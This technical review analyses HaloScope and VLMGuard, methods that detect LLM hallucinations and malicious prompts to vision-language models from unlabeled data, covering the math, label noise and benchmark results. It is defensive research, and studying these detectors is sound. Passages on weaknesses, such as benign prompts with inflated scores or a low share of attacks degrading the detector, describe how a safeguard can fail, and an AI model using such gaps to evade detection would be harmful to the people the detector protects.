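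SAL also used its labeled set to choose the threshold, which required only normal pictures. HaloScope and VLMGuard choose the threshold T, the layer and the number of directions with validation sets of about 100 labeled examples. Fang and colleagues first pick the layer and number of directions that give the projection score the best AUROC on these examples. They then pick the T with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of malicious and benign prompts classified correctly. Both measures need examples of both kinds.

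Whether the labeled validation sets are small depends on what we compare them with. Fang and colleagues describe theirs as about 0.6% of the size of the unlabeled mixture, which is correct for their largest mixture, of 16,103 prompts. The other two mixtures had 981 and 1,281 prompts, so the validation set was about 10% and 8% of their size. Those two mixtures contained only four and six malicious prompts, so the validation set contained more malicious prompts than either mixture unless it was also almost entirely benign. HaloScope had 512 unlabeled answers on TruthfulQA, about five for each labeled one. The labels do not train either detector, but they help choose its settings, so "unlabeled" describes the training data and not the whole procedure.

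### The subspace score

The score that HaloScope and VLMGuard share requires one pass of each example through the model and one matrix calculation.

The procedure first takes each example's last-token vector at one chosen layer. In the HaloScope experiments with LLaMA-2-7b, this vector has 4,096 numbers. The procedure then averages the N examples' vectors to get μ and subtracts μ from each, which gives N centered vectors f₁ to f_N.

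Next, it stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix F and computes the singular value decomposition, F = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V, v₁, is the direction along which the examples extend farthest, meaning that it maximizes the sum of squared projections ⟨f_i, v⟩². Each later column v_j maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular value σ_j is the square root of the sum for v_j. Statisticians call this calculation principal component analysis.

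Each example then gets the score

ζ_i = (1/k) Σ_j σ_j ⟨f_i, v_j⟩²

where the sum runs over the top k directions. An example scores high if it lies far from the average along directions in which the whole collection varies a lot. Examples with scores above T go into the suspicious group, and the rest go into the normal one. The two groups provide the pseudo-labels for a second-stage classifier.

Because its terms are squared, the score does not depend on which side of the average an example lies on. If malicious prompts all lie to the right of the average along v₁, a harmless prompt equally far to the left gets the same score.

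The subspace score weights directions in nearly the opposite way to the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts directions in which the data vary a lot. The weightings differ because the variation is measured on different data. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers use normal examples, so a large deviation in a high-variation direction means little because normal examples often differ there too. For the subspace score, they use an unlabeled mixture, and Du and colleagues count on the abnormal examples to account for much of the variation in the top directions. If the normal examples account for it instead, the subspace score emphasizes the directions that the Mahalanobis distance would discount.

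### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a mixture has eight normal points, four at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1), and two abnormal points at (5, 0). Subtracting the average, (1, 0), moves the normal points to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the abnormal points to (4, 0).

The sum of squares is 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40 along the horizontal axis and 8 × 1 = 8 along the vertical axis. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so the top direction is the axis with the larger sum, which is the horizontal one. If k = 1 and we leave out the weight, which multiplies every score by the same number, each normal point scores 1 and each abnormal point scores 16. Any threshold between 1 and 16 separates the groups perfectly.

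If the normal points move to (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the abnormal ones stay where they are, the average is still (1, 0) and the horizontal sum is still 40, but the vertical sum is now 8 × 9 = 72. The top direction becomes vertical, so the normal points score 9, the abnormal points score 0, and the method picks the wrong group. The abnormal points are as far from the average as before, and only the spread of the normal points has changed. Truthful answers on very different topics might have such a spread, as might harmless prompts of very different lengths.

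Adding a second direction (k = 2) fixes this case. The unweighted score is then half the squared distance from the average, which is 5 for the normal points and 8 for the abnormal ones. The weighted scores are 41 and 51, so the abnormal points still score higher, but the scores are relatively closer because the weighting favors the vertical direction. If the normal points are at (0, 3.5) and (0, −3.5) instead, the unweighted score still ranks the abnormal points higher (8 against 6.6), but the weighted score ranks them lower (51 against 64). Weighting by singular values therefore helps when the abnormal examples dominate the top directions and hurts otherwise.

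### When the top direction finds the malicious prompts

Fang and colleagues derive a condition under which the first kind of outcome must occur. They split the covariance matrix of the mixture, which records how much it varies in each direction, into two parts:

Σ = [(1 − π)Σ_b + πΣ_m] + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

The bracketed term, Σ_within, is the variation within the groups, calculated as the average of the benign covariance Σ_b and the malicious covariance Σ_m, weighted by each group's share. The last term is the variation between the groups, which exists only because their averages differ. The vector δ runs from the benign average to the malicious one, and Δ is its length.

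The top direction is the one in which the sum of both parts is largest. Fang and colleagues prove that it lies within 45 degrees of the line through the two averages if

π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2‖Σ_within‖

where ‖Σ_within‖ is the largest within-group variance in any direction. In the example above, π is 0.2 and Δ² is 25, so the left side is 4. With the normal points at (0, ±1), the largest within-group variance is 0.8, and the condition holds because 4 is more than 1.6. With the points at (0, ±3), the variance is 7.2, and the condition fails because 4 is less than 14.4.

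The condition is very hard to meet when malicious prompts are rare. At VLMGuard's usual π of 0.005, Δ² must be about 402 times the largest within-group variance, so the two averages must be about 20 standard deviations apart. At a π of 0.1, a factor of about 22 is enough. Rarity keeps malicious prompts from shifting the average much, but it also reduces their influence on the top direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the within-group variation were equal in all directions, for instance, any difference between the averages would determine the top direction.

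For the score with k directions, Fang and colleagues define α_k as the share of δ's squared length that lies within the top k directions. It is 1 if these directions fully contain the line between the averages and 0 if they miss it completely. They prove that the average score of malicious prompts exceeds that of benign ones by at least

(1 − 2π)α_kΔ² − 2kσ²

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction (here σ is not a singular value).

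The first term is the difference between the two averages' squared distances from the center of the mixture. The malicious average lies (1 − π)Δ from the center and the benign average lies πΔ from it on the other side, so the difference is (1 − π)²Δ² − π²Δ² = (1 − 2π)Δ². The second term allows for the benign prompts being much more scattered than the malicious ones. Because the malicious prompts' variance cannot be negative, the benign prompts' scatter can lower the gap by at most kσ², and the proof would also work with kσ² in place of 2kσ².

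In the worked example with the normal points at (0, ±1), the bound for k = 1 is 0.6 × 25 − 2 = 13, and the true gap is 15. With the points at (0, ±3), α₁ is 0 and the bound is −18, which does not guarantee a positive gap. The true gap is −9.

To test whether the top directions contain the malicious one in practice, Fang and colleagues measured α_k on the representations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. At a π of 0.005, α₁₀ was between 0.80 and 0.89 on their three mixtures, and α₃ was between 0.56 and 0.65. This is a strong result, since ten random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would contain less than 1% of δ. But it does not show that the malicious prompts created the top directions. Representations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and the averages of two groups of prompts that differ in subject or style might also differ mainly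 along the top directions.

A high α_k also isn't enough to make the bound positive. With k = 10, α₁₀ = 0.8 and π = 0.005, Δ² must still be more than about 25 times σ². This is far easier to satisfy than a factor of 402, but the measurements of α_k don't show that it is satisfied.

The theorem also differs from the method in that it covers the plain sum of squared projections, while VLMGuard multiplies each squared projection by its singular value. The same proof works with the weights, but the result then depends on whether δ lies in the most heavily weighted directions. The gap between α₃ and α₁₀ suggests that a fair part of δ lies in directions with less weight. The proof also uses the true covariance of the whole population of prompts. Fang and colleagues omit the step from there to a finite sample, which is a large one for a mixture with six malicious prompts.

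The bound is uninformative when π exceeds one half, because 1 − 2π is negative and makes the whole expression negative. The mixture's average is then closer to the malicious group, so the benign prompts stand out. The main text of the VLMGuard paper gives an informal version of the result whose leading term, (1 − π)Δ², is positive for any π below 1, so it does not show this limit. Fang and colleagues nevertheless report good detection with 90% malicious prompts, which their theory does not explain. HaloScope has no theorem, but it would have the same difficulty with a model that answers most questions wrongly.

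### Which layer and which token

Both papers vary the design of the score and measure the AUROC of the complete detector after second-stage training. Their results therefore show how each choice affects the detector's final performance, not how well the score alone separates the groups of examples.

HaloScope and VLMGuard both worked best with middle layers. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b, which has 32 layers, HaloScope's AUROC rose until roughly layers 8 to 14 and then declined. VLMGuard showed the same pattern with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Du and colleagues suggest that early layers are still gathering context, while the last ones specialize in choosing the next token. Adding up the scores from all layers did worse than using the best single layer, by 6 to 13 points for HaloScope and 5 to 10 for VLMGuard.

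VLMGuard's performance also depended on the position of the token. On a mixture of two safety benchmarks, VLGuard and MSSBench, the last text token gave an AUROC of 92%. Tokens one third and two thirds of the way through the text gave 83% and 85%, and the average over all tokens gave 88%. One would expect this if malicious intent often becomes clear only late in a prompt.

The best place to read the vector within a layer depended on the model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the result. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to its input to produce its own output. The table shows the AUROC for vectors from each of these places.

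| Model and data | Layer output | Attention output | Feedforward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 78.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | 69.0% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLGuard and MSSBench | 92.0% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, VLGuard and MSSBench | 87.1% | 90.5% | 85.8% |

No place was best for all four models, so anyone who uses the method with a new model has to test each place. Both papers' main results use the best place for each model, with the same figures as in these comparisons. If the researchers chose the place by looking at these test figures, the main results are somewhat too favorable. On another of the three VLMGuard mixtures, the choice of place changed the result for LLaVA by 5 points, enough to decide whether VLMGuard beat its closest competitor.

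### How many directions and what weights

HaloScope did best with a moderate number of directions (k) in tests of 1 to 10, and so did VLMGuard in tests of 1 to 15, but SAL did best with just one. With textures as the outliers, SAL's miss rate rose steadily from 5.7% with one direction to 7.8% with six. This may be partly because SAL gave all directions equal weight when it used several. It may also be because gradients measured from a clean reference point leave less unrelated variation to influence the top direction, so a second or third is less necessary.

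Weighting by singular values improved the results slightly in all seven reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.8 points for HaloScope and 2.3 to 3.9 points for VLMGuard. A gain of one or two points in a single comparison is weak evidence that the weights help, because the results also vary for other reasons. VLMGuard's results had a spread of up to about 3 points between runs. HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 75.5% with 500 unlabeled answers and 78.6% with 512, and twelve more answers can hardly explain that difference. Since all seven comparisons showed gains, the weights probably help a little on these datasets, but the worked example shows that they may not help on others.

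The choice of score made a much bigger difference. Du and colleagues kept HaloScope's second stage but sorted the unlabeled answers with three existing hallucination scores instead. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning. SelfCheckGPT tests whether sampled answers contradict the answer being checked. The third score came from an improved version of Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a small classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

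| Score used for sorting | TruthfulQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace score | 78.6% | 94.0% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, improved | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 57.4% | 52.5% |

On TyDi QA, a reading-comprehension benchmark that supplies a passage with each question, the subspace score led by 9 to 11 points, well beyond the variation between runs. The comparison used only LLaMA-2-7b, but it is the best evidence in the HaloScope paper that the decomposition finds something that uncertainty and consistency scores miss.

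The choice of threshold T mattered less than the choice of layer or place of extraction. Fang and colleagues set T at various percentiles of the training scores on the mixture of VLGuard and MSSBench, and VLMGuard's AUROC stayed above 90% at the 60th percentile and every higher percentile they tried. At the 60th percentile, the suspicious group contains about 512 of the 1,281 prompts, of which at most six can be malicious. The final detector therefore worked well even when almost 99% of the prompts it was trained to classify as malicious were harmless.

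## Training a classifier on noisy automatic labels

HaloScope and VLMGuard use the subspace score only to sort the unlabeled examples into two groups. They then train a small neural network to tell the groups apart, and use it to classify new answers and prompts. The group assignments serve as pseudo-labels for training. They depend only on the score and its cutoff, so many of them may be wrong.

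### The network and its output

The classifier takes the same last-token vector as the subspace score and outputs one number. HaloScope's network has two layers and VLMGuard's has three, both with an intermediate size of 1,024.

Training pushes the output up for one group and down for the other. Let z be the output for examples in the first group and the negative of the output for examples in the second, so that z is positive when the output's sign matches the pseudo-label. VLMGuard uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), and HaloScope uses the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which is a smoothed count of errors. At z = −10, the logistic loss is about 10 and still rising as z falls, while the sigmoid loss has flattened out just below 1. An example whose output strongly disagrees with a wrong label can therefore continue to influence VLMGuard's network when it would barely affect HaloScope's.

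Both methods average the loss within each group and add the two averages, so a group of 20 prompts counts as much as a group of 1,261.

HaloScope and VLMGuard both convert the classifier's output for a new example to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−output)), which turns an output of 2 into 0.88. A high score in HaloScope means the answer looks truthful, so the system flags answers that score below a threshold. VLMGuard flags prompts that score at or above a threshold, because a high score there means the prompt looks malicious.

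Neither number is the probability that an output is true or that a prompt is malicious. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the classifier that minimizes the sigmoid loss indicates which class is more likely, but not by how much. The logistic loss lets one recover a probability, but in VLMGuard it would be the probability that a prompt belongs to the suspicious group, calculated as if the two groups were equally common.

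### Five malicious prompts out of twenty

Fang and colleagues counted the errors in VLMGuard's pseudo-labels on the mixture of VLGuard and MSSBench. They kept the 1,275 benign prompts and varied the number of malicious ones.

| π | Malicious prompts in the mixture | Prompts flagged | Flagged and malicious | Malicious but labeled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
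| 0.05 | 67 | 113 | 62 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 142 | 213 | 135 | 7 |

At a π of 0.005, the cutoff flags 20 of the 1,281 prompts, and five of these are malicious, so the precision is 25%. The recall, the share of malicious prompts flagged, is 83%, because one of the six malicious prompts remains among the 1,261 labeled benign.

Fang and colleagues also report that 98.75% of the pseudo-labels are correct, but labeling every prompt benign would be right 99.5% of the time. The precision is more informative. A quarter of the prompts labeled malicious are in fact malicious, compared with about 0.5% of all prompts, so the score has concentrated the malicious prompts about fiftyfold. Even so, three quarters of the examples used to teach the network to recognize malicious prompts are harmless, and because of the averaging, each of them has 63 times the weight of a prompt in the large group.

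### When wrong labels do no harm

Wrong labels can be harmless if the errors are random. Suppose the 15 wrongly flagged prompts are typical benign prompts and the five correctly flagged ones are typical malicious prompts. Let a be the share of malicious prompts in the suspicious group and b their share in the other group. We can then calculate a detector's AUROC on the pseudo-labels, which is the probability that a random prompt from the suspicious group scores higher than a random prompt from the other group.

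With probability a(1 − b), the suspicious prompt is malicious and the other is benign, and the detector ranks them correctly as often as its true AUROC says. With probability (1 − a)b the two are the wrong way round, so its success rate is 1 − AUROC. In all other cases both prompts are of the same kind and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

AUROC on pseudo-labels = (a − b) × true AUROC + (1 − a + b)/2

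For a = 0.25 and b = 0.0008, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 62% on the pseudo-labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% would have 57%, and guessing would have 50%. The differences between detectors are smaller but their order is the same, so the network that does best on the pseudo-labels also does best on the true labels.

The AUROC changes in jumps, so a network can't be trained on it directly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for a smooth loss if it is symmetric, meaning that the losses at z and −z always add up to the same number. Their proof covers both ranking and the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the two groups, as HaloScope's and VLMGuard's training does. The sigmoid loss is symmetric because its two values always add up to 1, but the logistic loss isn't, and it leaves extra terms that can change which classifier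 comes out best. In their experiments with corrupted labels, symmetric losses did significantly better than many well-known alternatives, so HaloScope's choice looks safer.

The factor a − b measures how much of the signal remains. It is 0.25 when π is 0.005 and 0.63 when π is 0.1. Any positive value would be enough with unlimited data, but impure groups still affect learning when data are finite, as *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) points out, and five correctly flagged prompts are very little data.

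### When the classifier copies the score's errors

The errors are systematic, though. The 15 benign prompts are in the suspicious group because their subspace scores are unusually high, and the missed malicious prompt has a low score.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study label errors whose probability depends on the example. They require the two error rates, malicious labeled benign and benign labeled malicious, to add up to less than 1 for every possible input. The average rates for VLMGuard's pseudo-labels, 1 in 6 and 15 in 1,275, add up to only 0.18. But any prompt above the cutoff is labeled malicious whatever it really is, so its two error rates are 0 and 1, and the condition fails. Menon and colleagues note that when the sum is exactly 1, the label carries no information about the truth.

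A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would therefore learn the cutoff rule itself, including its mistakes. The second stage can improve on the score only if the network does not reproduce its training labels perfectly.

The short training helps explain this. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope has 512 unlabeled answers and processes them in a single batch, so 50 passes through the data update the weights only 50 times. With vectors from LLaMA-2-7b, the first layer alone has about four million weights, so the network could probably memorize every label if it trained for much longer. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) warns that deep networks easily overfit noisy labels and cites earlier findings that stopping training early is crucial.

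A simplified example shows how a classifier trained on a score's noisy labels could outperform the score itself. If a linear classifier's weights start at zero, its first update with either loss moves them in the direction from the benign group's average vector to the suspicious group's. Suppose the large benign group averages (0, 0), and the suspicious group contains five malicious prompts at (4, 0) and 15 false alarms scattered at the same distance from the origin in directions that cancel out. The suspicious group then averages (1, 0), so the classifier ranks prompts by how far to the right they are. It ranks the malicious prompts highest and a false alarm at (−4, 0) lowest, whereas a score built from squared distances would rate them equally.

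Now suppose that all 15 false alarms are at (0, 4) because they are unusually long. The suspicious group's average becomes (1, 3), so the classifier learns to detect length, giving a long harmless prompt a score of 12 and a malicious one a score of 4. The networks in HaloScope and VLMGuard are not linear and get more than one update, but whether the wrongly flagged examples have something in common should matter for them too.

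### Evidence that the second stage helps

Both papers compare the trained classifier with direct projection, which uses each test example's subspace score as the detector. The classifier had a higher AUROC on all four question-answering datasets that Du and colleagues tested with LLaMA-2-7b, and on all three mixtures that Fang and colleagues tested with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

As described in the previous section, Du and colleagues also trained HaloScope's classifier on pseudo-labels from three existing hallucination scores. Their main results include each score used alone, so we can see what the training added in each case.

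| Score | TruthfulQA, alone | TruthfulQA, with classifier | TyDi QA, alone | TyDi QA, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.2% | 66.0% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 53.0% | 57.4% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, improved | 68.0% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 82.8% |

The AUROC rose by 1 to 4 points in all six comparisons. Some of this may be due to tuning, because the classifier's settings were chosen on labeled validation examples. The gains are also small compared with the differences between the scores. SelfCheckGPT was close to chance on TyDi QA both before and after the training, so the classifier seems to slightly improve the score it learns from but can't make a bad score useful.

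The back-translation test described earlier is the most direct evidence that the classifier does more than copy the subspace score. Paraphrasing harmless prompts inflated their subspace scores, but the classifier separated them from malicious prompts more clearly than the subspace score did. A perfect copy would have given them the same inflated scores.

Fang and colleagues say the result occurs because the classifier can use the whole vector and learn to discount variation in phrasing. This fits the linear example, in which harmless deviations cancel out if they point in different directions. However, the test covers only rewording by machine translation, which leaves a prompt's length and layout mostly unchanged. If the wrongly flagged training prompts had all been long, for example, this test would probably not have revealed it.

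If the subspace score is a good detector, a classifier that roughly copies it will be a fairly good one too. This may be why VLMGuard still worked when the cutoff was so low that almost 99% of the suspicious group was harmless. The remaining signal a − b was then about 0.01 at most, and the network is unlikely to have learned much from six malicious prompts among 500 others. It could more easily have learned what high-scoring prompts have in common.

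### The share of malicious prompts

On VLGuard and MSSBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLMGuard's AUROC was 88.16% at a π of 0.001, 91.95% at 0.005 and 96.71% at 0.1. For π above 0.1, the AUROC stayed between 94% and 97%, and it was 95.78% at a π of 0.9.

The result at 0.001 is surprising because the mixture contained only one malicious prompt. A network can't learn the variety of malicious prompts in the test set from one example, and one prompt among nearly 1,300 can hardly have determined the top directions. More likely, malicious prompts already differ from benign ones along directions in which benign prompts vary a lot, and the labeled validation set helped to pick a layer where this is true. Fang and colleagues could have tested this with a mixture containing no malicious prompts, but they used no ratio below 0.001.

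Malicious prompts appear to shape the subspace when their ratio, π, is higher. On the same mixture, the top three directions contained 56% of the squared distance between the benign and malicious averages at a π of 0.005, and 89% at a π of 0.05.

These experiments changed the number and share of malicious prompts together. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the malicious prompts fixed and varied only the benign ones. The shares in this table are calculated assuming the usual six malicious prompts.

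| Benign prompts | Share of malicious prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7% | 97.81% |
| 200 | 2.9% | 97.44% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 96.18% |
| 600 | 1.0% | 94.12% |
| 800 | 0.7% | 92.77% |
| 1,275 | 0.5% | 91.95% |

More data made the detector worse. It did slightly better with six malicious prompts among 100 benign ones than with 142 among 1,275, so on this dataset the share of malicious prompts appears to matter more than their number. The covariance formula from the previous section suggests that this is because the difference between the groups adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along the line between their averages. This term is more than eleven times as large with 100 benign prompts as with 1,275.

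That is awkward for a method designed to train on user logs, because collecting more traffic that is mostly harmless doesn't raise the share of attacks. Fang and colleagues suggest filtering out benign prompts from time to time. This requires a way to identify them, since deleting prompts at random would leave the share unchanged. An engineer could discard the prompts that the current detector scores lowest, at the risk of also discarding attacks that it misses.

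The theorem on the subspace score does not explain the result at π = 0.9, but it allows the method to succeed there if malicious prompts are much more scattered than benign ones and so still score higher on average. Validation could then favor the layers and directions where this is true.

Fang and colleagues also write that they kept the benign prompts unchanged and varied the number of malicious ones, but the training set has only 1,326 malicious prompts. With 1,275 benign prompts, a π of 0.7 would take 2,975 malicious prompts, and a π of 0.9 would take 11,475. Fang and colleagues must have used fewer benign prompts or repeated malicious ones. Shrinking the benign pool raised the AUROC in the other experiment, so the results at 0.7 and 0.9 are hard to compare with the rest.

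### What the hundred labels contribute

HaloScope and VLMGuard both use a validation set of about 100 labeled examples to choose their settings, although Du and colleagues write that HaloScope does not rely on any manual annotation, and Fang and colleagues describe VLMGuard as requiring no labeled data. Two of the VLMGuard mixtures contained only a handful of malicious prompts, so much of what the system learns about such prompts may come from the validation set.

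Zhu and colleagues examined the same practice in weakly supervised learning, where models are trained on noisy labels from sources such as keyword rules. They tested five methods on eight English datasets, for tasks such as classifying topics and recognizing names. All five methods outperformed the noisy labels they had trained on when the validation set was correctly labeled. When the validation labels were noisy too, the methods barely outperformed them, and the settings chosen using those validation labels were no better than random ones.

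With fewer than five clean validation examples per class, COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, still outperformed a model trained directly on those examples. On most of the datasets where each text gets a single label, direct training overtook COSINE at 10 to 20 examples per class, although for recognizing names this could take several hundred sentences. Letting the weakly supervised methods also train on the clean examples didn't restore their advantage, because they hardly outperformed simply training on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterward.

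A hundred validation examples, if evenly divided, are 50 per class, well above the point where direct training usually won. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak supervision as useful only if it significantly outperforms a model trained on the validation labels alone. Neither HaloScope nor VLMGuard reports this comparison. Both papers compare their detector with one trained on a complete labeled training set. That is a harder standard in one way, but it doesn't show whether the unlabeled data were needed. The missing experiment would take little compute, since it only requires training the same small network on the 100 labeled vectors.

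The outcome isn't obvious, because Zhu and colleagues trained entire language models on tasks with common classes, whereas here a small network learns from fixed vectors. The unlabeled data might also add information that 100 labels can't, such as how varied benign prompts are. When Du and colleagues cut HaloScope's unlabeled answers on TruthfulQA to 100, the AUROC was still 73.3%, compared with 78.6% for all 512. At that size the unlabeled answers no longer outnumber the labeled ones, so it would be especially interesting to know how well a classifier trained only on the labeled answers performs.

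The need for labels could be reduced. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from known examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, object that many methods choose their settings on validation sets with labeled examples of both classes, although the task is supposed to provide labels for only one. They propose instead to compute the AUROC between the known and unlabeled examples, treating all the unlabeled ones as members of the other class.

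This is the earlier formula with a = 1 and b = π, so the proxy equals (1 − π) × AUROC + π/2. On average, it ranks detectors in the same order as the true AUROC, and using it doesn't require knowing π. For VLMGuard at a π of 0.005, the proxy would be almost identical to the true AUROC, and engineers could choose the layer and the number of directions with a few dozen known attacks and an ordinary log. The balanced accuracy that VLMGuard uses to choose its cutoff follows the same formula, so choosing the cutoff wouldn't require labeled benign prompts either.

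HaloScope could compare known hallucinations with unlabeled answers in the same way, but the signal would be weaker for a model that is often wrong. If 40% of the unlabeled answers were false, a true difference of 10 points between two detectors would shrink to 6. In both cases, the known examples must be typical of the abnormal ones in the mixture, and attacks collected last year may not resemble this year's.

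## How well unlabeled answers train a hallucination detector

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope in 2024 on four collections of questions: TruthfulQA (817 questions), TriviaQA (9,960), the English part of TyDi QA (3,696), and CoQA (7,983), which also supplies a passage to read. The models were LLaMA-2-chat and OPT, in versions with roughly 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used a quarter of each collection for testing, 100 more questions for validation, and the answers to the rest as the unlabeled mixture.

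Du and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned measure of the similarity between two texts, to decide which answers were false. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer was above 0.5. The test labels therefore also came from a score and a cutoff, and they matter a great deal.

### The rival detectors

Most of the rivals rely on asking the model the same question repeatedly, ten times in these experiments.

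We compute semantic entropy by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and treating each group's share as a probability. If eight of ten answers say Canberra and two say Sydney, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. EigenScore compares the sampled answers' hidden representations instead of their meanings. It computes the eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix, which are large when the representations are far apart.

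SelfCheckGPT uses a second, smaller language model to look for contradictions. Lexical similarity, a cruder method, measures only how much wording the samples share. Length-normalized entropy measures how improbable the sampled answers were per token, averaged across the samples.

All of these methods have a blind spot for misconceptions that the model repeats in all ten samples.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) classifies hidden representations without repeated sampling. The original version learns from answers written by people. Du and colleagues built an improved version that learns from the model's own answers, as HaloScope does.

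### Large gains on some questions and small ones on others

HaloScope had the highest AUROC in all eight comparisons with the smaller models.

| Model and questions | HaloScope | Best rival | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 78.64% | 67.95% (CCS, improved) | 10.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, TriviaQA | 77.40% | 75.96% (lexical similarity) | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, CoQA | 76.42% | 74.70% (lexical similarity) | 1.7 |
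| LLaMA-2-7b, TyDi QA | 94.04% | 80.38% (CCS, improved) | 13.7 |
| OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | 73.17% | 63.91% (CCS, improved) | 9.3 |
| OPT-6.7b, TriviaQA | 72.36% | 71.49% (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.9 |
| OPT-6.7b, CoQA | 77.64% | 71.23% (length-normalized entropy) | 6.4 |
| OPT-6.7b, TyDi QA | 80.98% | 75.28% (SelfCheckGPT) | 5.7 |

HaloScope's small leads on TriviaQA are weak evidence that it beats the other methods. With about 2,490 answers in the test set, chance alone typically moves an AUROC of this size by about one point. Du and colleagues also tuned HaloScope on labeled validation examples but ran the other methods with the default settings from their original papers. This difference in tuning could easily account for a point or two.

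The lead on TruthfulQA is more convincing. The test set has only about 204 answers, so the AUROC typically varies by 3 points or more by chance, but a second random split gave nearly the same lead, 76.4% against 65.2%. Part of the lead probably arises because sampling methods miss errors that the model repeats, and the model is likely to repeat its misconceptions on TruthfulQA. With LLaMA-2-7b, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 73% on TriviaQA but only 62% on TruthfulQA.

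This explanation fits TyDi QA less well. On that dataset, SelfCheckGPT did slightly worse than chance with LLaMA-2-7b but was the best competing method with OPT-6.7b, so its success depended on the model as well as the questions.

HaloScope also takes less compute than the sampling methods because it needs only the answer that the user will see, so it would be useful even if it were only as accurate as they are.

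HaloScope did better with the 13-billion-parameter models than with the smaller ones. It reached 80.4% on TruthfulQA and 95.7% on TyDi QA with LLaMA-2, and 82.4% and 81.6% on the same datasets with OPT. At this size, Du and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, not with CCS, the strongest competing method on TruthfulQA.

A classifier trained on the same TruthfulQA answers with every label supplied reached 81.0%, only 2.4 points above HaloScope. With such a small test set, that gap could be due to chance. If this result were typical, labeling the answers would hardly be worth the effort.

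### The same method on newer models

It was not typical. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) ran HaloScope on LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, two later families of open models, in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. Two of HaloScope's three authors worked on this paper, so it is not an independent test, but a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain any low scores.

Park and colleagues kept TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added SciQ, which contains science questions, and NQ Open, which contains real Google searches. The table gives AUROCs for HaloScope, the best of nine competing methods that use no labels, Park and colleagues' new steering vector method, and SAPLMA, a small network trained on hidden representations with all the answers labeled.

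| Model and questions | HaloScope | Best rival without labels | SAPLMA, all labels | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, TruthfulQA | 70.6% | 71.4% (perplexity) | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, TriviaQA | 76.2% | 80.2% (SelfCheckGPT) | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, SciQ | 76.1% | 77.1% (CCS) | 77.3% | 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8b, NQ Open | 62.7% | 62.6% (CCS) | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, TruthfulQA | 81.3% | 73.7% (self-evaluation) | 81.7% | 87.3% |
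| Qwen-2.5-7b, TriviaQA | 73.4% | 63.1% (lexical similarity) | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, SciQ | 76.6% | 65.9% (semantic entropy) | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b, NQ Open | 65.7% | 65.3% (semantic entropy) | 67.9% | 73.8% |

With LLaMA-3.1-8b, HaloScope lost its advantage. It was level with CCS on NQ Open, and a different method beat it on each of the other three collections. Even perplexity, which needs no training, did slightly better on TruthfulQA, where HaloScope had led by a wide margin a year earlier. But with Qwen-2.5-7b, HaloScope led by 8 to 11 points on three of the four collections. An engineer therefore has to test both HaloScope and a simple uncertainty score on a new model to know which will do better.

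HaloScope is more consistent than any single rival, though. The best rival changes from row to row, so nobody could know in advance which one to choose. SelfCheckGPT, for example, had an AUROC of 80% on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8b and 62% with Qwen-2.5-7b.

The comparison with SAPLMA, which trains on fully labeled answers, gives a better idea of how much labels help. SAPLMA scored less than half a point higher than HaloScope in two of the eight rows and between 7 and 9 points higher in three others. Its network differs from HaloScope's, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

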